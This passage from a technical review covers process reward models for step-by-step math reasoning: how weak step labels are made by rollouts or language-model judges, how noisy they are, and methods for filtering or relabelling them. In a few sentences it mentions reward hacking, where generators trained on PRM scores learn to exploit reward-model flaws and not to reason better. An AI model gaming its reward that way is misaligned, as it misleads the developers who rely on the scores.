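# Testing process reward models trained on noisy step labels under distribution shift

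## What is a process reward model, and what would make it robust?

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a written solution, usually mathematics that a language model has worked through line by line, and gives each step a numerical score. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to the whole solution and is trained on whether the final answer was right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that researchers first developed PRMs extensively for mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists applications in code, robotics and software agents.

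Paying experts to label every step is expensive, so most PRMs learn from weak labels, which are generated automatically and not checked by an expert. Many of these labels are wrong. People then use the PRM on solutions that differ systematically from its training data (a distribution shift), often because the problems are harder. Testing a PRM under those conditions takes care, partly because the same score from two PRMs can mean different things.

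### One wrong step in five

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a failed attempt by its generator, the model that writes the solutions, to find the average test score in a class of 30 students where 20 scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. The table condenses the attempt to five steps. The step scores are invented to show what a PRM might return.

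| Step | Text | Correct? | PRM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. | yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | 90 × 8 = 720, so the total is 80 × 20 + 720 + 100 × 2. | yes | 0.97 |
| 3 | By the distributive property, that equals 80 × 21 + 720 + 100. | no | 0.10 |
| 4 | 80 × 21 = 1,680, and 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500. | follows from step 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33, so the average is 83.33. | follows from step 4 | 0.90 |

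The correct total is 2,520 and the correct average is 84. Step 3 replaces 100 × 2 with 80 + 100, making the total 20 points too low, and the low score at step 3 shows where the error is. A good ORM would give the whole attempt one low score, say 0.05, because 83.33 is wrong, but that score wouldn't show which step caused the error. Automatic grading for ORM training also checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number gets a good label.

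The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but both steps build on an error, which makes them hard to label. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled each step by whether all the steps so far were correct, so steps 4 and 5 would be wrong. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleted every step after a wrong one from their training data. A PRM whose training data end at the first error has no target for later steps, so the two 0.90s in the table have no agreed meaning and can't simply be called mistakes.

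### The score and the training loss

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write the score of step t as

$$r_t = R_\theta(P, s_1, \dots, s_t), \qquad 0 < r_t < 1,$$

where P is the problem, s₁ to s_t are the steps so far, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Later steps don't appear in the formula, so a PRM can score a solution that is still unfinished. An ORM takes the problem and the complete solution and returns a single r. (Some authors use the term ORM more loosely. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) the single score may also represent human preference.)

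Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between scores and labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right].$$

Here T is the number of steps, and y_t is 1 if step t is labelled correct and 0 if it is labelled wrong. An ORM's loss has the same form, with one term per solution. Step 3 of the example has a score of 0.10. With the true label, 0, it adds only −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss. With a false positive label (a wrong step labelled correct), it adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30, and training pushes the score up.

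Labels can also be fractions. Some developers set y_t to 5/8 if a model correctly finishes the solution from step t in five of eight attempts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) objects that a second batch of attempts could give a different fraction, so a PRM that fits 5/8 exactly may be fitting sampling noise.

### Scoring PRMs and PRMs that write a critique

Most PRMs work as classifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is typical. According to its model card, the user inserts a special marker after each step and reads off the probability that the marker belongs to the positive class. One pass over the text scores every step.

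A generative PRM writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression of three PRM types. A discriminative PRM outputs a number directly. A "direct generative" PRM answers Yes or No to each step, with the probability of Yes as the score, but writes no reasoning. GenPRM writes an analysis and a short Python program for each step, runs the program, and then produces the probability of Yes. It can do this several times per step and average the results, which takes far more compute than a single pass. Because the critiques are randomly sampled, running a generative PRM once gives only one of the scores it could produce.

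The training labels can differ as well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that reasons about the steps in writing but is rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. Its training uses no step labels. The approach assumes that checking steps accurately makes outcome predictions more accurate.

### From step scores to a solution score

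Comparing whole solutions requires an aggregation rule, which turns each solution's step scores into one number. The common rules are the minimum, the product, the mean, the sum and the last score. Suppose the flawed solution above competes with a correct solution to the same problem, and the PRM gives the correct solution's steps moderate scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70.

| Rule | Flawed solution | Correct solution | Rule selects |
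| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | correct |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.22 | correct |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.74 | flawed |
| Sum | 3.85 | 3.70 | flawed |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.70 | flawed |

The PRM found the error, but three of the five rules discarded that information. Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. The product has a slight bias against long solutions. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, while five steps at 0.93 each give 0.70. On their own test, the choice of rule made little difference (78.2% of problems solved with the product, 77.6% with the minimum), but it can't be ignored in general. In one comparison of PRMs, Xie and colleagues use the mean for most models, the minimum for one and the sum for another, so the differences between its rows aren't purely differences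 between PRMs.

### What people use the scores for

In Best-of-N, a generator writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues tested values of N up to 1,860. Zhang and colleagues used 8, which is closer to what most users could run.

Guided search uses the scores before the solution is complete. Uesato and colleagues had their generator propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until they reached an answer. They used this procedure to produce training data. At test time, step-by-step selection had a final-answer error one or two percentage points higher than ranking finished solutions. *CMCTS* (2025), a tree-search method, uses the PRM's probability for the "positive" label as the value of a candidate step.

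In reinforcement learning, step scores become the reward that trains the generator. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a PRM to reward the language model Mistral-7B at the end of each step, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. With an ORM's reward at the end of each solution, it reached 81.8%. On the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with the PRM and to 31.3% with the ORM. But rewarding every step also gives the generator more to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to game when they are badly specified.

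### Early history, and how the score acquired a second meaning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision, using GSM8K. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which gave them 1,560 labelled solutions after cleaning. When the PRM and the ORM each picked among the same generator's solutions, final-answer error was similar, at 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. The ORM's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels it had trained on, though the team suspected this effect might be specific to that dataset.

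In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to MATH and used far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, which they released as PRM800K. Their PRM clearly beat the ORM, and the gap widened as N grew. Collecting the labels required a large human labelling operation.

Later the same year, Math-Shepherd removed the need for human step labels. Wang and colleagues had a rollout model (a model that finishes partial solutions many times to produce step labels) continue from each step eight times, and labelled the step good if any continuation reached the right answer. This made PRM training cheap, but it also changed what the labels measured. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", so a PRM trained on these labels learns to predict that potential.

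So a step score can be either of two things. A correctness score estimates the probability that the step is correct. A success score estimates the probability that the solution, continued from here, will end in the right answer:

$$q_t = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{final answer correct} \mid P, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

where π is the model that does the continuing. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name PRM for models that judge correctness and call the other kind value models, and *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) draws much the same line while conceding that the literature often blurs it. The blur persists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) simply defines a PRM's step score as the probability of a correct final answer.

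A step's correctness score and success score can differ widely on real problems. Lightman and colleagues show a solution to "Simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°", which their generator got right in about 0.1% of attempts. An early step correctly rewrites the tangent as sine over cosine, so its correctness score should be near 1. But such a routine step can hardly improve the odds of reaching the right answer, so if the same generator continues from there, the success score should stay close to zero.

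The class average problem shows the reverse, where a wrong step could get a high success score. Step 3 is wrong, so its correctness score should be near 0. But the generator solves that problem 93.5% of the time, and a rollout model that checks its earlier steps might well correct the error and still reach 84. If it did so in six of eight attempts, the success score would be 0.75.

The success score also differs from correctness in that it depends on π, which causes problems when developers train a PRM to predict one and test it on the other. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the probability relative to a particular language model. If a strong model replaces a weak one, the true success score of the same step goes up, but its correctness doesn't change. According to *SCAN* (2025), a PRM trained on rollout labels estimates the potential of the rollout model that made them. Xie and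 colleagues regard this as a defect because they think the correctness of a step shouldn't depend on which model continues it. They are right if the PRM's job is to find errors. The success score is the useful one for deciding how many more samples a problem deserves, which is how *Know What You Don't Know* uses it.

The aggregation rule also has to match what the scores measure. In the table of rules, using the last score selected the flawed solution. If those numbers had been success scores, step 5 would have scored near zero because it commits to a wrong answer, and using the last score would have worked. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in Best-of-8 selection. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge.

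Papers differ on which borderline steps count as correct. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false, or if reaching the solution would require undoing it. Lightman and colleagues used a neutral label for valid steps that make no progress. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether PRMs flag redundant steps, although redundancy leaves the solution correct. A PRM that follows its training labels can therefore fail a test that defines correctness differently.

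### What robustness means here

A PRM is robust to a named shift if its reliability falls only a little when that shift occurs. Checking a claim of robustness requires a measure of reliability, a baseline on data like the training data, and a particular shift. The level of reliability matters as well as the drop, because a PRM that gives every step 0.9 is useless even though it loses nothing under any shift.

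These are the shifts that matter most in practice:

- Harder problems contain longer chains of reasoning and subtler errors than the problems behind the training labels.
- Another subject, such as chemistry or programming, brings other facts and other kinds of mistake.
- Another format or length changes where one step ends and the next begins, or how many scores the aggregation rule has to combine.
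- Another generator makes different errors in a different style, and if the scores are success scores it may also change the true values that the PRM should output.
- Selection for high scores, whether by Best-of-N, search or reinforcement learning, fills the pool with whatever the PRM overrates, even when the problems and the original generator stay the same.

The last of these comes partly from using the PRM itself. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that generators trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model without getting better at reasoning.

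Lightman and colleagues ran an early test of a PRM under distribution shift. They used Best-of-100 on questions from American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics that were too recent for the models to have seen. The PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. They concluded that the PRM could tolerate a modest amount of shift. However, that PRM was trained on human labels, and the test counted only final answers, so it doesn't show how well the step scores held up.

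## How are weak step labels made, and how often are they wrong?

Developers make weak labels in two main ways. Monte Carlo labels, the kind used for Math-Shepherd, come from a rollout model's attempts to finish the solution. Judge labels come from a language model that marks each step as correct or incorrect.

### Monte Carlo labels

To label step t, a developer cuts the solution off after that step and gives the problem and the first t steps to a rollout model. The rollout model finishes the solution K times, with random sampling so that the endings differ. A program compares each final answer with the known answer. If c of the K endings match, the two usual labels are

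$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{K}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

Because this procedure doesn't check the step itself, the wrong step 3 in the class average problem would get a hard label of 1 if even one of eight endings corrected the error.

The procedure also uses a lot of compute. With K = 8, a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, as *SCAN* points out. One way to use less is to test the steps in order and stop at the first one whose rollouts all fail. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search, which tests a middle step, then moves to the later half if any rollout succeeded or the earlier half if none did. Both shortcuts make a single false negative label (a correct step labelled wrong) more harmful, because it determines where the first error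 is supposed to be and the search then tests no later steps.

The hard rule labels a step correct if just one of eight rollouts reaches the right answer, but stricter rules gave worse PRMs. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. As they raised the threshold for a "correct" label from zero to 7/8, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, also found that stricter thresholds gave worse PRMs, using 16 rollouts per step on problems that include images. They attribute this to strict thresholds rejecting correct steps in hard problems along with wrong steps whose rollouts reached the right answer by luck.

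### The arithmetic of eight rollouts

Let r be the probability that one rollout from a given step reaches the right answer. All K rollouts fail with probability (1 − r)^K, so the step gets a hard label of "correct" with probability

$$\Pr(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-r)^K.$$

The success rates in this table are invented, and the rest follows from the formula.

| Step | r | Average soft label | Labelled correct, K = 8 | Labelled correct, K = 64 |
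| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, hard problem | 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| Correct, easier problem | 0.60 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong, often repaired | 0.30 | 0.30 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong, rarely repaired | 0.02 | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |

With eight rollouts, the correct step in the hard problem, where each rollout has a 5% chance of success, gets the wrong label about 66% of the time (0.95^8). At a 60% success rate, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. A wrong step that the rollout model repairs 30% of the time is labeled correct 94% of the time.

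More rollouts would give most of the correct steps in hard problems the right hard label, but they'd also give the model more chances to repair a wrong step, which would then be labelled correct. Wang and colleagues checked Math-Shepherd's labels against 160 GSM8K steps that they had labelled by hand. The accuracy of the hard labels reached 86% at K = 4 and then declined as K grew, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels don't have this problem, since extra rollouts only make the estimate of r more precise. But in the table, the correct step in the hard problem has a lower soft label than the wrong step that the model often repairs, and more rollouts won't reverse that order.

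The chance of a wrong label depends on r, which depends on how hard the problem is and on which rollout model the developer picked. If every label instead had the same chance η of being flipped, with η below one half, correct steps would be labeled "correct" more often than wrong steps (1 − η against η), and a PRM with enough data could still learn to tell them apart. In the table, correct steps get that label less often than wrong steps (34% against 94%), so training on more data of the same kind would only repeat the mistake. Li and colleagues use a constant flip rate in part of their theory, but they call it an approximation and say the real noise varies from step to step.

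They also calculate how far to trust a "correct" label given the number of successes behind it. If every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any rollouts, the probability that r is below one half is 98% after one success in eight and 9% after six. A "correct" label resting on one success is weak evidence that r is high. The step may still be correct, because a correct step in a hard problem can also have a low r.

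Relying on the final answer also causes errors when the reference answer is wrong, because the program then rejects every rollout that solves the problem correctly. *SCAN* reports that adding some synthetic problem sets made its PRM much worse, and its developers suspected that unsolvable problems and incorrect reference answers were the cause.

The other error occurs when a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Rollouts from its later steps will nearly always succeed, so the flaw goes unnoticed. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the correct answer. The checkers found flawed steps in 5.1% of the solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of olympiad-level problems.

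### Too early or too late

*SCAN* measured these errors on real solutions. It applied hard labels with eight rollouts per step to the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions, using four rollout models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. For each solution, it compared the first step labelled wrong with the first step human experts marked wrong. Each rollout model also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. *SCAN* uses the share of right answers, which it calls self-confidence, to measure how well the model can solve that problem.

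Labels that put the error too early occurred mostly on problems with low self-confidence. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the rollout model is given a correct start but still can't finish the solution. The effect compounds over several steps. If a solution begins with three correct steps that each have r = 0.05, each step has a 0.34 chance of getting the right label, so the chance that all three do is 0.34³, or about 4%.

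Labels that put the error too late depended more on the model. For the stronger Qwen models, they were concentrated on problems with high self-confidence, where the model can repair a mistake until it is too serious to fix. For the Llama models, they were spread more evenly. On problems that the model solved at least three quarters of the time, misplaced error labels were usually only a few steps late.

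Some flawed solutions had no steps labeled as errors. Among all solutions with no labeled errors, the share that actually contained one was much lower when self-confidence was high. This may be partly because solutions to easy problems contain fewer errors to miss.

Overall, 56.2% of the labelled solutions were noisy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A solution counts as clean only if its labels place the first error exactly where the experts did, or correctly find none. This standard is strict, but training a PRM to find the first error requires labels that locate it correctly.

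*SCAN* concludes that labels are best when the rollout model's ability matches the problem's difficulty, since a model that is too strong recovers from any error and one that is too weak fails from any starting point. This is slightly at odds with the study's own data, in which most exact labels were on problems the model could already solve. On ProcessBench, at least, problems that were too hard for the rollout model seem to have done more harm than problems that were too easy.

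### Agreement with human step labels

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels for each step in a test subset of PRM800K, using seven Qwen2.5 models. F1 in this table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
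| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

Between 33% and 39% of the step labels disagreed with human labels. Using a bigger model didn't help much. The 32B model was less accurate than the smallest math model, which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

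Wang and colleagues had found higher accuracy (86%) and a clear benefit from larger rollout models. However, they checked only 160 steps, which gives a margin of about five points either way, and the problems were much easier. The steps came from the GSM8K training set, and the rollout model had trained on an expanded version of that set. When they removed the test questions from the training data in a separate comparison, the labels matched the human ones markedly less well. The 86% is therefore closer to a best case, in which the rollout model has already trained on the questions. The benefit of size may have run out for a similar reason. A larger model helps while most errors come from failing to finish a sound solution, but helps less once most of them come from repairing a bad one.

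A PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels can learn to score wrong steps highly, as one of Xie and colleagues' cases shows. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM gave that step 88.9 out of 100. A capable rollout model could easily factor 481 on its next line, so steps like this would often have been labeled "correct" in training.

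### Judge labels

A judge can label steps without rollouts or a known answer. The prompt reproduced in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which follows one from Zhang and colleagues, provides the problem and the solution divided into numbered paragraphs. The judge must check each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and stop at the first error because later paragraphs may depend on it. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a reasoning model follows written rules to label every step, including those after the first error. The developers supported this approach with a manual inspection of the model's labels.

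Because the judge reads the step, it can catch a mistake that a rollout model would have repaired, but it can also miss one that it doesn't understand. *SCAN* collects ProcessBench results on how often judges correctly named the first wrong step in a flawed solution or reported no error in a flawless one.

| Judge | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, flawless | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, flawless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
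| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.5% | 100.0% | 6.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |

All four models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but many existing PRMs were trained on labels from judges of this generation. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which rarely objected to a sound solution but failed to locate most of the errors in solutions to hard problems. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview located more of the errors but also found fault with about a third of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions. So difficulty affects judge labels too, and judges differ in whether they tend to miss errors or flag correct work.

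Judges sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used off-the-shelf reasoning models as judges, and a substantial number of the outputs contained no usable verdict. Some judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others ran out of tokens or got stuck in a loop. Judges are also sensitive to the prompt's wording and the order of its contents, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), so two developers using the same judge may get different labels.

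Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions with both the judge and the Monte Carlo method. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of the solutions, so at least one was wrong about each of the rest. Consensus filtering relies on this agreement, but agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct.

They then trained one PRM on each set of labels. The judge-labelled PRM did better on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 46.5 against 40.1. Both PRMs were trained on the same solutions, so the difference comes from the labels. In Best-of-8 selection, the Monte Carlo PRM was slightly ahead, at 65.9% against 65.3%. That makes sense if Monte Carlo labels locate errors poorly but still carry useful information about which solutions will end in the right answer. A third PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels, reached an F1 of 56.5 with less than a third as many solutions.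 But those solutions were different, so label quality may not explain the whole gap.

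## What does filtering weak labels fix, and what does it leave?

In Qwen's data, Monte Carlo and judge labels put the first error at the same step in only about 40% of solutions. A developer can discard the other 60%, as Zhang and colleagues do, or try to repair their labels. Xie and colleagues keep every solution and change labels. *SCAN* selects problems that the rollout model can usually solve, then softens the labels near the supposed error. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps by how far several labellers agree and trains on a deliberate mixture of steps where they agree and steps where they disagree.

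### Keeping what two labellers agree on

Consensus filtering compares where two labelling methods locate the first error. If the rollouts first fail at step 5 and the judge also flags step 5 first, the filter keeps the solution. If the judge first flags step 3, or flags nothing, it discards the whole solution, including any early steps on which the labels matched.

Zhang and colleagues cut 860,000 solutions to about 350,000 this way. The resulting PRM had an F1 of 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 for one trained on all the judge labels. The similarity to the judge-label result makes sense, because every label that survives the filter is also the judge's label. At this scale, the filter matched the judge labels with less training data, but it required running both labelling methods on all 860,000 solutions.

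The filter looks more valuable with more data. Training on 3 million solutions with plain Monte Carlo labels gave an F1 of 40.2, so more than tripling the noisy data barely raised F1. Filtering those 3 million down to 1.5 million raised it to 66.5. But the comparison doesn't include a PRM trained on judge labels for all 3 million, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from requiring agreement between the two kinds of label and how much from using a judge.

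The gain also depended on using hard labels. With soft labels, the same 1.5 million solutions gave an F1 of only 49.3, and Best-of-8 accuracy stayed at 65.4%, while hard labels raised it to 67.2%. The filter checks the position of the first error but not the soft labels of the steps before it, so a correct step in a hard problem can keep a soft label as low as 0.125 even when the judge accepts the step.

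### Selecting problems the rollout model can solve

*SCAN* tries to clean Monte Carlo labels without a judge. It has the rollout model attempt each of 7,500 problems from the MATH training set 64 or 128 times to estimate the model's self-confidence on that problem (the share of right answers). It drops problems with low self-confidence.

On the remaining problems, solutions with the right answer go into the training set as flawless, with no rollouts at all. Solutions with a wrong answer get eight rollouts per step, in order, until a step has no successes. Call that step $t_e$, the supposed first error. The label for step t is then

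$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t/s,\; 1) & \text{if } t_e - t \le d \\ 1 & \text{if } t_e - t > d, \end{cases}$$

where $c_t$ is the share of successful rollouts from step t, s is the self-confidence, and d is a tolerance distance, set to 2. Steps well before the supposed error therefore get a hard label, while the two steps just before it get a fraction.

In an invented example, the rollout model solves the problem 75% of the time. The solution goes wrong at step 4, but some rollouts repair the error.

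| Step | Correct? | Successful rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | SCAN label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | no | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | builds on step 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 6 | builds on step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hard labels place the error two steps late, so they train the PRM to accept step 4. The SCAN label for step 4 is 0.38 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.50, so training at least no longer pushes the score towards 1. SCAN also keeps the labels for the three correct steps at 1, whereas soft labels would lower them. The drawback is that steps 4 and 5 would get the same low labels even if they were correct and the real error were at step 6.

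Dividing by self-confidence makes labels from different rollout models comparable. If a weak model solves a problem 40% of the time and also succeeds in 40% of rollouts from a correct step, the step's label is 1. A strong model with 90% for both gives the step the same label. This matters because *SCAN* mixes labels from three rollout models in its larger training set.

But because s is never above 1, dividing by it can only raise a label or leave it unchanged. This helps when a step is correct but the rollout model struggles to finish from it. It doesn't fix the labels of wrong steps that the model repairs, and may make them slightly worse. For example, suppose the strong model repairs a wrong step 80% of the time. If the step is close enough to the supposed error to get a fractional label, dividing by an s of 0.9 raises that label from 0.8 to about 0.89.

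*SCAN* estimated the effect on noise with the ProcessBench solutions. The share of noisy solutions fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the rollout model, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Part of these large reductions comes from selection, which leaves out the problems on which the rollouts were least reliable, mostly the hard ones.

*SCAN* acknowledges that the method also can't find an error inside a solution that reaches the right answer. In a check of 60 errors, its PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. The samples are small, but the gap is plausible for a PRM trained on labels that don't come from checking the reasoning itself.

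A judge can do some of that checking. When *SCAN* added labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, its cleaned Monte Carlo labels still produced a better PRM than ordinary ones (60.8 against 52.5 on ProcessBench, with 100,000 solutions each). So agreement with a judge hadn't removed all the noise that affected the PRM's performance.

### Discounting repairs, then trusting the PRM

Xie and colleagues deal with repairs directly. They use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check each rollout that reaches the right answer for a later step that explicitly revises or rejects step t. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for step t. They then apply the usual hard rule to the corrected counts.

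In the class average problem, a rollout that restores the missing 20 points and reaches 84 would no longer count in favour of step 3. But the hard rule needs just one success, so the step would still be labelled correct if the judge missed a single repair. For a wrong step that the rollout model repairs 30% of the time, the chance of a false positive with eight rollouts was 94% without the judge. If the judge catches 90% of repairs, only 3% of rollouts count as successes, and that chance falls to 1 − 0.97⁸, or 22%. If the judge catches 70%, the chance is still 53%.

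This correction can only change successes to failures, so it can't fix the label of a correct step whose rollouts all fail. If the judge sees a repair where there was none, it may also create a new false negative label. On the PRM800K test subset, the share of labels that disagreed with human ones fell modestly, from 33–39% to 29–33%, depending on the models used.

The next part of the method changes labels during training. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels, have it score every training step, and compute

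$$y'_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta \\ y_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A step with a label of 1 and a PRM score of 0.2 gets a new label of 0.2. The procedure then retrains the PRM on the new labels and repeats, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. By the last round, even a score of 0.85 replaces a label of 1, so the PRM's score overrides the label wherever the two differ noticeably.

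Relabelling steps where the PRM strongly disagrees with the label is justified on the grounds that few labels are wrong by this point, so the label is probably bad. That's hard to accept as stated, because roughly three in ten labels still disagree with human ones. It may be true of scattered mistakes. But if correct steps are labelled as incorrect throughout the hard problems, the PRM learns to mark them incorrect too, so it doesn't disagree with the labels and relabelling leaves the mistakes in place.

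Even so, both parts improved the PRM. Its ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the repair check and to 57.4 after relabelling. Its score for the step that wrongly treats 481 as prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8. The original PRM also gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23, and the repair check alone raised this score to 90.6. This is a little surprising, since the check never raises a label. Perhaps removing false positives elsewhere helped the PRM learn to recognize correct steps.

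### Agreement among labellers and among neighbours

Chan and colleagues work in biology, where a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong mechanism and qualified annotators are scarce. Their questions come from PerturbQA, a benchmark built from experiments that suppress one gene in a cell and measure the others. Some questions ask whether the activity of a second gene changes, and the rest ask whether it rises or falls. The language model Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 solutions, with more than 4.2 million steps in total.

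Six labellers marked each step. Three were the same judge, Qwen3-32B, given either no background, facts from a biological knowledge graph, or those facts plus worked examples. The other three were smaller Qwen3 models that ran eight rollouts from each step and used a success rate of one half as the threshold for marking it correct. The majority verdict became the training label.

The method then computes two measures of agreement for each step. The first is the labellers' agreement on the step itself, which is 1 − p(1 − p) if a share p of them call it correct. Six votes to none gives 1, five to one gives 0.86, and an even split gives 0.75. The second, the neighbourhood score, is the average of that agreement over the 20 steps with the most similar text, as measured by vectors from a separate model. The method can also restrict these neighbours to steps about similar genes, judging similarity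 by protein sequence (the ESM version) or by microscope images of cells after the gene is suppressed (the CellProfiler version).

The neighbourhood score doesn't compare a step's label with its neighbours' labels. If all six labellers call a step correct and all of its neighbours wrong, the step still counts as well supported.

The steps fall into four groups, P1 to P4, according to whether each of the two measures is high or low. The table gives the PRM's F1 score on the held-out cells, described below, after training on one group alone or on that group plus P1.

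| Group | Labellers agree | Labellers agree on neighbours | F1, this group alone | F1, with P1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | yes | yes | 63.4% | – |
| P2 | yes | no | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| P3 | no | yes | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| P4 | no | no | 52.4% | 64.2% |

Chan and colleagues use the groups in two ways. Balanced sampling adds one solution at a time, each time choosing one with many steps from the group furthest below a quarter of the selected steps. Masking keeps a solution's full text but excludes steps in chosen groups from the training loss. Balanced sampling is close to the opposite of consensus filtering. P1 makes up about 62% of the step labels, so an even mixture has to discard many steps that the labellers easily agree on and add steps that they dispute.

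### Results on new cells, a new generator and a new task

Chan and colleagues trained on three human cell lines, HepG2, Jurkat and K562, and held out a fourth, RPE1. In each test, a generator wrote eight solutions, the PRM picked one, and F1 measured whether its final answer was right. (This is ordinary classification F1, not ProcessBench F1.)

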